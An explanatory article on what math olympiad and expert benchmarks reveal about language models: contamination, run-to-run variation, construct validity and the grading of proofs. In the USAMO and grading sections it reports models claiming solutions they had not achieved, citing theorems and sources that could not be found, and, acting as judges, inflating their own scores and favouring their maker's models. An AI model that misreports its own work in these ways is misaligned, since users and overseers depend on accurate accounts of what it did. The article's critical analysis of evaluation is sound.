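# What olympiad problems and expert question sets measure about language models: peak performance and reliability

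## The tests and how models are scored on them

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that answers written questions by producing more text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic release new models every few months, and researchers compare them by giving them the same exams, called benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Many of the best-known benchmarks now use problems from mathematics contests for gifted students, up to the International Mathematical Olympiad, or very hard questions written for them by specialists. People tend to take a high score as a sign that a model is very capable. They often also take it as a sign that they can depend on the model in their own work, but that claim needs more evidence.

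### Contests and expert question sets

In a final-answer contest, only a short answer counts. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) works this way, with whole numbers from 0 to 999 as answers, and so does much of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). For example, a simple problem in this format might be to find the remainder when 2 to the power 100 is divided by 125. A student who answers 1 gets full marks, whether by using the right theorem, multiplying everything out or guessing. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), who run models on newly published contests in their *MathArena* project, consider this a weakness of the format because a model can reach the right number by spotting a pattern or trying every case.

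Proof contests close that gap. At the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam competition for American undergraduates, contestants write out a whole argument and graders mark all of it. A very easy example would be to prove that n² + 1 is never divisible by 3 for any whole number n. A contestant could write that n leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3, so n² leaves 0 or 1, and n² + 1 leaves 1 or 2. Testing the first thousand values of n and finding no exception would earn almost no marks. The USAMO and the IMO have only six problems each, and the Putnam has only twelve.

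Expert question sets go beyond school mathematics. A typical question might give the starting materials and conditions of a chemical reaction and ask which of four products results. GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, some multiple-choice and some with a short written answer. FrontierMath is a private set of problems that require a background in research mathematics. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) lists AIME, HMMT and GPQA among the tests that most developers' reports include.

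### Why the tests got harder

MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam, was once used the way these tests are now. It has 57 parts, spread over the humanities, the social sciences, mathematics and the natural sciences. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that by early 2025 the best models were scoring above 90% on it. When scores are that high, the top models are all within a few points of one another, and even a much better model could score only slightly higher. This is called saturation, and it was the stated reason for building the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark.

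Harder tests saturate too. After models saturated GSM8K and MATH, two popular sets of school-level math problems, attention moved to AIME. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the follow-up from the MathArena project, describes both AIME and HMMT as saturated, with GPT-5.5 scoring 97% on each. It recommends keeping them for smaller models and for testing new training methods, since they no longer distinguish between the leading models.

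A high score can also come from contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the model's training data. Contest problems go online within days, and training data comes largely from the internet. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of training methods, reports that some models can complete half of that year's problems from memory yet fail on benchmarks published after their training data ended. Those models' scores on the 2024 AIME partly measure recall.

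Test builders have two main defences. MathArena runs models on a contest as soon as the problems appear, and flags any model released afterwards. FrontierMath keeps its problems private. This makes leaks less likely, but outsiders cannot check the problems or rerun the test, and Balunovic and colleagues object that some organisations have had access that others lacked. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions and a further private set, which the organisers use to detect models that are merely fitted to the public ones.

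### From answers to a score

Scoring starts with an answer key, the list of reference answers. On a final-answer problem, a model may write a correct answer in a different form from the one in the key, such as √8 instead of 2√2. MathArena therefore uses a program that turns each answer into a symbolic expression and tests whether the two are equal. MathArena then asks a second language model, called a model judge, whether the answer means the same as the one in the key. If the program and the judge give different results, a person looks at the answer.

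Proofs can't be graded against an answer key, so for its 2025 contests MathArena had human experts write a marking scheme for each problem, with points for partial progress, and two of them graded every solution independently. Language models now do part of this grading because human grading is slow and expensive, but *Beyond Benchmarks* found that some model judges scored solutions noticeably too high, and it kept a final human review.

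The headline score is usually average accuracy, the share of all answers that were right. In MathArena's test on AIME 2025, for example, each model made four attempts (independent runs) at each of the 30 problems, giving 120 answers. GPT-5 scored 95.0%, so it got 114 right and six wrong.

### Why the same model gives different answers

MathArena asks each question four times because a language model often gives different answers to the same question. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every possible next token, and the software converts these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. Each step depends on the tokens already chosen, so one unlucky draw early in a solution can change everything after it.

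A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In the formula used by Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, a token with score y_i has probability

exp(y_i / T) / Σ_j exp(y_j / T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. Suppose there are only two candidates, with scores 2 and 1. At T = 1 the software picks the first about 73% of the time. At T = 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and at T = 0.1 practically always. "Temperature zero" means that the software skips the draw and takes the top token every time.

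In theory that should make the output identical on every run, but it usually doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Companies that serve a model to many customers process their requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The calculations behind a user's answer therefore vary very slightly with how busy the server is. The difference is usually far too small to matter, but when the two top-ranked tokens are almost equally likely to come next, it can change which one the model picks, and the outputs of the two runs diverge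 from then on.

The company, an AI developer, tested this by giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. This is good evidence for the explanation, at least for this model. The fix was slower, however. In a speed test on a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds, compared with 26 using the ordinary software.

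Users of commercial models mostly cannot apply this fix, and Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero. Many recent models don't offer the setting at all. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 5 rejects it. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer) also reject it, while DeepSeek's accepts the setting but ignores it. This may matter less than it seems. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) repeated one test five times on each of ten models, and the only model run at temperature zero was no more consistent across runs than the nine without that control.

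### How far scores move

Chance can change a model's score substantially on a small test. AIME has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points to a single run. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models 20 times each, changing only the seed (the number that starts the random draws). Scores on contest problems varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. Many of the improvements other researchers had reported for models of this size fell within that spread.

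Changing the machine can have a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, with the software always choosing the most probable token. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME differed by up to 9%, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). Storing numbers with more digits largely removed the differences, which again suggests that rounding causes them.

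Scores on larger tests vary much less between runs. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of models built mainly for Arabic, reports three runs of each model on every benchmark, and almost 90% of the results moved by less than one point. The exceptions were mostly small tests, and the one that moved most had 100 questions. We would expect this if individual answers change more or less independently, because the gains and losses cancel out over thousands of questions.

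A model's overall score can stay steady while its answers to individual questions change. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran 12 models 30 times on each of six benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, and then broke down the variation in the question-by-question results. Shifts that affected a whole run accounted for less than 1% of the variation. About 27% remained unexplained after accounting for the benchmark, the model, question difficulty and each model's particular strengths. That remainder would include any variation from answers that change between runs.

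### Being able to solve a problem and being dependable at it

GPT-5 averaged 95% on AIME 2025, with six wrong answers over four attempts at each of the 30 problems. The average doesn't show how those errors were distributed. GPT-5 may have failed one problem on all four attempts and another on two. Or it may have missed six different problems once each, in which case it can solve all 30 but might get any of those six wrong next time.

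Atil and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 100 multiple-choice questions in college mathematics ten times at temperature zero, without asking it to write out its reasoning. Its median score was 69%, but it answered 88 of the questions correctly at least once and only 44 correctly all ten times. GPT-4o is an old model and current ones are far stronger at mathematics, so the figures are out of date. They still show that a single average can differ widely from both the share of questions a model can answer and the share it answers reliably.

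The first count measures peak performance, which is what a model can achieve with many tries or in favourable conditions. The second is one measure of reliability, which is how far someone can depend on the model: whether it gets the same problem right again, copes when the wording changes, and gives some warning when it is likely to be wrong. Peak performance can overstate a model's ability, particularly on multiple-choice questions. An older open model, Mixtral-8x7B, answered 75 of the same 100 questions correctly at least once, but only three correctly every time. Its median score was about 32%, and blind guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of the 75 must have been lucky guesses.

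Whether peak performance or reliability matters more depends on whether the user can check the result. A mathematician with software that verifies proofs can run a model a hundred times and keep the one proof that passes. Someone who asks once and has no answer key has to rely on whatever answer the model gives.

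## Deciding what a score is meant to show

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. People could take that result to support any of these claims, which get stronger down the list:

- The model can solve problems like these.
- The model usually solves problems like these.
- The model reasons well in mathematics.
- People can trust the model with mathematical work that nobody checks.

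A high olympiad score is good evidence that a model can solve olympiad problems, but weak evidence that it can work unchecked. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability the tester wants to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things like personality, which nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, since nobody can measure reasoning directly either.

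### From an ability to a claim

Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a chain with four parts. The phenomenon is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, the task is what the model has to do, the metric is the rule for turning its answers into a number, and the claim is what people conclude about the ability. In GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key.

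A GSM8K problem takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a model could reason correctly and still get the wrong answer by multiplying badly. The people who built GSM8K gave their own model a calculator for this reason. But the calculator isn't part of the benchmark, so two teams could get different scores for the same model if only one of them supplied it. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression, such as 37 × 48, which the scoring program would then calculate. Overall, they judge GSM8K a valid test of grade-school mathematics but are more doubtful of claims that it tests "logical reasoning".

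Researchers distinguish several kinds of validity, and a test can do well on one and badly on another.

| Kind of validity | Question to ask | Example for a mathematics contest |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the problems cover all the important parts of the ability? | The USAMO has no statistics and no long calculations. |
| Predictive | Do scores predict later performance? | Models with higher scores should go on to make fewer mistakes in real mathematical work. |
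| Ecological | Does the test resemble the setting where people will use the model? | A contest problem is complete and has a known solution, while an engineer's data may have gaps or errors. |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with other tests of the same ability? | A model that beats another on the USAMO should usually beat it on the Putnam too. |
| Discriminant | Do scores agree less with tests of other abilities? | USAMO scores should follow Putnam scores more closely than they follow scores on a history quiz. |

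The AIME uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, because students sit it without calculators. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score would therefore not predict how well it does with larger numbers, which language models handle less well. A developer could get round this by letting the model run code, but the score would then measure the model and the code together.

### How often benchmark builders justify their claims

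To find out how carefully researchers think about what a benchmark score is meant to show, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these down to 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Then 29 expert reviewers answered a set of questions about each paper.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used a complete real-world task. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its builders said it did. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so some of the reported differences between models may be due to chance.

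The percentages are approximate because many of the questions called for judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside the conferences, and everything after 2024, including Humanity's Last Exam. It is still good evidence that a benchmark published at a respected conference may not support the claims people base on it.

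### Solving olympiad problems once, and usually solving them

Each USAMO problem is worth seven points. If graders marked four attempts at each of the six problems, the maximum would be 168 points. A score of 98% would mean that the model lost about three points, so it must have written a complete or nearly complete proof of every problem.

Even one correct proof of a hard olympiad problem is strong evidence that a model can solve problems like it, because lucky guessing doesn't produce valid proofs. This holds only if someone has checked that the graders were not too generous, that the problem and its solution were not in the training data, and that the model had no outside help.

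The claim that the model *usually* solves such problems is about future problems as well as these six. Running the model again on the same contest would show how reliably it solves those six, but not whether they happened to suit it. A model that can solve 70% of all olympiad problems and fails on the rest would still solve all six in about 12% of contests (0.7⁶) if each contest's problems were drawn at random. To support the stronger claim, the developer would need results from several contests and would have to count every attempt, not just the best.

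### Reasoning well in mathematics

Contest results are weaker evidence of general ability in language models than in people. A teenager who wins a gold medal at the IMO can almost certainly handle school algebra and notice when a question contains irrelevant information, but a language model with the same score may not.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes AI systems' abilities as "jagged", meaning that a system can do very well at some difficult tasks and fail at easier ones. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six IMO problems under competition-like conditions, a gold-medal score. Yet leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work. The review also cites research in which models' accuracy on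 mathematics problems fell significantly when researchers added irrelevant information to the question. Models have improved since the review came out in February 2026, so its list of weaknesses is partly out of date.

Reports of jaggedness need careful reading too. *AI Can Win a Gold Medal in Mathematics* (ScienceBlog, 2026) reports that the kind of model that wins olympiad gold reads a photographed analogue clock correctly only about half the time. A clock can show 720 different times to the nearest minute, so random guesses would almost never be right, and the article is wrong to say that a coin flip would do as well. A model that gets half of them right has some ability to read clocks, but it is too unreliable to use for telling the time.

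The unevenness may have several causes, some of them mundane. In *The future of intelligence*, a Google DeepMind podcast episode from December 2025, the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, discussed why a model can win olympiad gold and still make trivial mistakes when someone poses a question in a certain way. For example, a model may miscount the letters in a word because it receives text as tokens and may not have access to the separate letters. Hassabis expected developers to fix such problems one by one. But he thought that today's systems lack consistency more generally, and that they don't reliably use their extra thinking time to check their answers.

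Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suspects that the way companies train models is partly to blame for the gap between the models' test results and their economic impact. He discussed the gap with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Much of today's training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts it according to how well it did. Sutskever thinks that researchers, perhaps without meaning to, choose tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on.

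Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but with even more narrow practice. If he is right, we can infer less about a model from its contest score than we could about a person with the same score. His comparison is an analogy, not an experiment, and he said he wasn't sure of the explanation.

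### Looking for a general ability behind the scores

One way to test the idea is to compare many models on many tests. If several mathematics tests measure one underlying ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity). The link should also be stronger among the mathematics tests than between mathematics and, say, history (discriminant validity). Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, tries to put numbers on this. The starting point is a standard model from psychology:

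x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one language model's test scores, and f is its level on a few hidden abilities. L is a table of weights showing how much each test depends on each ability, and e is error specific to each test, such as error from confusing wording. If a test has a weight of 0.9 on mathematics and 0.1 on general knowledge, a model with levels of 2 and 1 on those abilities has an expected score of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 on the researcher's scale. In practice only the scores are known, and a computer searches for the weights and levels that fit the scores best. Two good mathematics tests should both get large weights on the same ability, and a history quiz should get a smaller one.

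Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions, including logic puzzles, counting and spotting sarcasm. Models that did well on one set tended to do well on the others, partly because larger models do better at nearly everything. The average correlation between sets was 0.64 (1 would be a perfect match in ranking and 0 no relationship), and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. With the standard method, a single dominant "ability" explained 72% of the variation the sets had in common, but Kearns argues that this ability was mostly a stand-in for size.

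The thesis proposes a method with two changes. It treats each model's size as an influence on its abilities, and it links abilities to scores by an S-shaped curve, since scores level off near random guessing at the bottom and 100% at the top. With both changes, the method produced three main abilities instead of one dominant one, and these explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, a feel for meaning, and keeping track of things over several steps.

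Most of this probably comes from the curve rather than the treatment of size, because a version with the curve but without size produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The versions that included size did better on measures that reward a good fit but penalise complexity, and slightly worse on other standard measures of fit.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a held-out task. For each of the 19 sets in turn, the new method used results from the weaker 80% of models to predict those of the top 20%. Its average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one set, so the experiment doesn't establish that the new method is better, though it may well be.

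The correlations count somewhat against the most pessimistic reading of Sutskever's analogy, because skill at one task generally went with skill at others. But the leaderboard that supplied the scores closed in March 2025, and many of its models may never have had the intensive contest training he described. Also, none of the 19 sets requires a proof. We therefore still don't know whether olympiad scores reflect a broad mathematical ability, though someone could test this by applying the same method to a large collection of contest results.

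For the model that scored 98% on the USAMO, the most useful evidence would come from mathematical tasks that make different demands. The developer could ask it to find the mistake in a proof, carry out a long calculation, solve a problem that includes irrelevant facts, or recognise that a statement is false. If the model did well on all of these, the developer would have much better grounds for saying that it reasons well in mathematics.

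### Relying on a model

To trust the model with unchecked work, a user needs evidence of its reliability, preferably from the work itself. If an engineering firm used a model for 1,000 structural calculations a day and it got 98% of them right, 20 a day would be wrong and nobody would know which. The USAMO score doesn't establish even that error rate, because earning 98% of the points on six proofs doesn't mean the model has a 98% chance of getting a beam calculation right. The firm would need to know how often the model fails on the firm's own calculations, how serious the errors are, and whether the model gives any warning of them.

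In medicine, for example, Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems have been more accurate than doctors at diagnosis in some simulated settings but lacked the reliability and consistency needed for clinical use. People checking the answers can catch some errors, but they also tend to trust wrong answers that sound fluent and confident. The review cites a study in which a model's accuracy when working alone did not reliably predict how well people did when they worked with it. A hospital that plans to have doctors supervise a model therefore has to test the doctors and the model together.

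### Looking for dangerous abilities

A low average score can be falsely reassuring when the test is meant to show whether a model could help a criminal break into a computer, because the criminal can try many times and only has to succeed once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, 200 attempts give about an 87% chance of at least one success.

Bean and colleagues describe an experiment by Phuong and colleagues in which repeated trials showed that models could do tasks they would fail on a typical attempt. The models' highest scores came from answers they were unlikely to produce. Safety testers therefore need to measure peak performance by using good prompts, giving the model the tools an attacker would have, and running it many times.

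Even then, failure is weaker evidence than success. A single success shows that a model can complete a dangerous task, but a model that never succeeds might have done so with a better prompt or more computing time. Bengio and colleagues note that results depend heavily on the particular examples and prompts, which makes it hard to show with high confidence that a system cannot do something.

Reliability still matters to an attacker who cannot test attempts in private. If the attacker has to make every attempt against a live system that raises an alarm, a 1% success rate is much less useful.

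## Testing with olympiad problems

A developer testing a model on olympiad problems must choose between new and old problems, between scoring final answers and scoring whole proofs, and between human and model graders. New problems, whole proofs and expert graders would give the strongest evidence. But only a few contests a year are hard enough, proof contests have few problems, and expert grading is slow, so most tests compromise on at least one of the three.

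### New problems or old ones

There are many old olympiad problems, but a model may have been trained on them. MathArena avoids this by testing models on new contests. The contest organisers have already checked that their problems are original, and the MathArena team runs the models within a few hours or days of each contest, which is probably too soon for a company to have trained a model on the problems.

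To see how much this matters, Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 AIME, which had been online for about a year, with their scores on the 2025 AIME. One contest may have been easier, so they used human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Suppose a student needed 12 correct answers to reach the top 5% in 2024 but only 11 in 2025. We would then expect a model that got 11 right in 2025 to get about 12 right in 2024.

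Many models beat this kind of expectation by 10 to 20 percentage points, and the open model QwQ-Preview-32B beat it by about 40. Ten points is only three problems, so a few problems that happened to suit language models could explain a gap of that size, but hardly one of 40 points. The gap was also much smaller for HMMT, a less famous contest whose problems are less likely to be in training data, so contamination is the best explanation.

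Even a new contest can contain old problems. The team searched the web and found similar versions of eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and one problem in HMMT 2025. Most of these problems were easy, so the team thinks they made little difference to the results.

Another approach is to rewrite old problems so that a model can't simply recall the answer. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, did this for IMO-Bench, a set of tests from Google DeepMind. They took 400 final-answer problems from past olympiads and changed the wording, the names of points or the numbers, or added irrelevant details. Some changes went deeper. One problem was about three positive numbers x, y and z, and the team replaced them with

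x = a + b − c, y = b + c − a, z = c + a − b,

where a, b and c are the sides of a triangle. Any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, so x, y and z are still positive and the mathematics is the same. But the problem now looks like one about triangles.

All the models did worse on the altered problems. We would expect that if they partly remembered the originals, but some of the changes also made the problems harder, so the drop doesn't measure contamination alone. Balunovic and colleagues also object to this approach because an altered problem still needs the same main idea as the original.

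Entirely new problems avoid both difficulties. IMO-Bench includes 30 hard proof problems. IMO medallists wrote 18 of them specially, and six come unchanged from the 2025 USAMO. OpenAI's o3 earned 52% of the points on the USAMO problems and only 15% on the new ones, while GPT-5, a newer model, earned 19% and 16%. o3 may have seen the USAMO problems before, but the sets are small and may differ in difficulty, so we can't tell from these scores.

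### Final answers or proofs

Final answers are much cheaper to grade than proofs, but they leave a lot out. The IMO-Bench results, all for models from 2025, give an idea of how much:

| Model | Final answers (400 problems) | Easier proofs (30 problems) | Harder proofs (30 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO version) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
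| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored almost the same on final answers, but o3 earned almost twice as many points on the easier proofs and more than five times as many on the harder ones. Someone who saw only the final-answer scores would have thought the two models equally good. Gemini's large lead calls for some caution, because Google DeepMind used these tests while developing that model and may have made choices that happened to suit the tests.

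### Proofs at the 2025 USAMO

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence of the gap. The researchers gave the six problems of the 2025 USAMO to several leading models within hours of the contest, and later added newer models for a total of 11. Each model made four attempts at each problem. The four graders had been on their countries' IMO teams or reached the final stage of selection for them.

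DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 averaged 2.0 points out of 42, just under 5%. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, no model released before the contest did better. *Proof or Bluff?* counts Gemini 2.5 Pro as an earlier model in one passage, which would raise the best pre-contest score to about 25%, but the tested version is dated a few days after the contest. The highest score overall was 12.6 points, or 30%, by a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1.

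That 30% average combines very different results on individual problems. The May version of DeepSeek-R1 got full marks on problem 1 in all four attempts and no marks on problems 2, 3 and 5. Its average was low because there were problems it couldn't solve, not because it was inconsistent on problem 1.

The graders recorded the first serious error in each failed solution and sorted these errors into four types:

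- **Logic:** the model makes a step that doesn't follow. Claude 3.7 showed that something held in one case and then treated it as proved for all cases.
- **Assumption:** the model relies on something it hasn't proved. In a geometry problem, o3-mini took it for granted that a point lay outside a certain circle, which was false.
- **Creativity:** the model chooses an approach that cannot work. In a problem about a two-player game, most models argued that Bob would win, although Alice has a winning strategy.
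- **Algebra or arithmetic:** the model miscalculates, as the original DeepSeek-R1 did with a sum.

Logic errors were the most common. Most of the models calculated well, but they often declared a crucial step trivial, or checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held. They also tended to repeat the same wrong approach on every attempt, and when they did, more attempts would not have helped much.

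Petrov and colleagues blame some of this on training that rewards models for a correct final answer. For example, the model QwQ correctly found that all even numbers satisfied the conditions of problem 5, but then concluded that it should give a single number and answered "2".

The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, which is the most worrying result for someone relying on them. The exceptions were two attempts at problem 2 in which o3 admitted it couldn't give a rigorous proof. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro supported some of its failed proofs with theorems that don't seem to exist, and in all four of its attempts at problem 6 it cited sources the graders couldn't find.

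### One year later

On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%. The best average score rose from 2 points out of 42 to more than 41 in about a year. The problems and grading also differed, but neither difference could explain more than a small part of the increase.

Other models were much further behind on proofs than on final answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly perfect on the final-answer AIME 2026 but earned only 47.0% on the proof-based 2026 USAMO, so a top score on a final-answer contest did not mean that a model could write olympiad proofs. On the same USAMO, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 74.4%, and DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the best open model, earned 60.7%.

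The organisers of the 2025 Putnam competition agreed to mark six sets of AI solutions using the same graders and marking schemes as for the students. The best set scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants. The graders knew that AI had written the solutions, though not which model, and this could have made them stricter or more lenient. The organisers of another university contest, Miklós Schweitzer in Hungary, accepted one set of AI solutions without telling the graders that AI had written them.

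The Putnam score came from DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale running in a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, repeated tries or a way of checking its own work. The scaffold was taken from an earlier DeepSeek project. Someone who sends the same model a single question without it shouldn't expect the same quality of proof.

Contests for younger students can reveal weaknesses that the hardest ones don't. MathArena also uses Kangaroo, a multiple-choice contest aimed mainly at middle-school students, and gives each problem to the model as a picture. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.3% on it, far below its score on the AIME, which people find much harder. This weakness may not have lasted, since a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, had reached 100% on the papers for the oldest students by June 2026, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*.

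### The International Mathematical Olympiad

Companies have used the IMO to show off their best systems, often under conditions that ordinary users don't have. According to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, a Google system reached a silver-medal score in 2024 by solving four of the six problems, but it took two to three days. Human contestants get nine hours over two days.

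Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Math Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI used an experimental model that it didn't plan to release for some time. OpenAI said the model worked under the normal rules, with 4.5-hour sessions and no internet or calculator, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*.

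According to Google's announcement, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, its model explored several possible solutions at once and combined them before answering. Google had given it extra training on theorem-proving and other multi-step problems, along with a collection of good solutions and some general hints on how to approach IMO problems. IMO coordinators graded the result, according to a post by Hassabis that the blogger Simon Willison reproduced. In a statement carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the IMO's president confirmed the score and said that graders found most of the solutions easy to follow.

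Models available to the public did much worse on the same problems. Balunovic and colleagues had each of six models write 32 proofs of each problem and choose one in a knockout tournament, with the model itself judging each pair. GPT-5 came first with 16 points (38%), three short of a bronze medal, and its 24 selected proofs cost over $200. One of the human graders looked at some of the proofs before selection and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without it. This one person's rough estimate suggests that most of the 38% came from having many tries and a way to choose between them.

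Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the gold medals shouldn't have been very surprising. Ordinary models had already shown much of the skill these problems needed, so small improvements could turn near misses into complete solutions. If so, a jump in a contest score can exaggerate how much a model's underlying ability has changed.

In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), announced that their AI systems had scored 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which only seven of the 666 human contestants matched. AFP reports that companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules it entered under banned human help and that the IMO's organisers did the grading. Its model, dots-note-3.0, is the lightest in a family of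 three, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026).

Deedy Das, an investor, also gave the problems to four leading models and reported that all of them scored 42. AFP didn't explain how Das graded the proofs, so these scores are weaker evidence than official ones.

The fullest account of a perfect score is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The model wrote four independent solutions to each problem without tools or a scaffold. Its training data ended in May and the contest took place in July, so it can't have seen the problems in training. A panel of three models judged all 24 solutions correct. Human experts then graded one solution to each problem, which Anthropic had picked in advance by its position in the packet, and gave each 7 out of 7.

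This result is better evidence of reliability than the other IMO results, because Anthropic reported every attempt and not just the best. But two of the three judges were Anthropic's own models, and people checked only six of the 24 proofs. Also, one attempt ran out of space before the model had finished, and Anthropic reran it with a setting that makes the model think less. A user with the same limit would have got no complete answer on that attempt.

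### Human graders or model judges

Model judges grade final answers well. Luong and colleagues compared a judge built on Gemini 2.5 Pro with human graders on 800 answers, and the two disagreed on only nine. The judge mostly has to recognise a correct answer written in a different form.

A proof is harder to judge because an argument can look convincing and still have a gap. The grader has to find that gap even with a detailed marking scheme, or rubric. For problem 1 of the 2025 USAMO, about the digits of a large number, Petrov and colleagues gave one point for a formula for each digit, three for rewriting it in a more useful form, two for showing that the digits are large enough and one for finishing the proof.

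They then gave the rubrics and a correct solution to three models and had them grade the same proofs. Two of the models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, were far too generous. o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while the human graders gave them 0.9.

The remaining judge, o4-mini, was closer to the human graders but favoured models from OpenAI, the company that made it. On average, it gave OpenAI's four models 8.5 points more than the human graders did, and the other seven models 2.8 points more. The human graders ranked o4-mini fourth, but its own scores put it first. The pattern may reflect a preference for neat writing rather than for OpenAI's models as such, since Petrov and colleagues also found OpenAI's proofs unusually clear.

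For the 2026 USAMO, MathArena designed its grading to reduce these problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a rubric for each problem from several correct solutions. People heavily revised most of the drafts, some of which would have rejected small variations on a valid method. Gemini also rewrote all the proofs in a standard style so that presentation would influence the judges less.

A jury of three models then graded each proof and could run code to check calculations. If their marks were close, the lowest one counted, because model judges tend to be generous. If not, each judge saw all three assessments and graded again, and the lowest of the new marks counted. Finally, people reviewed every solution. The scores for three of the models were:

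| Who graded | GPT-5.4's proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs | Claude Opus 4.6's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury, then human review | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Jury | 95.2% | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |
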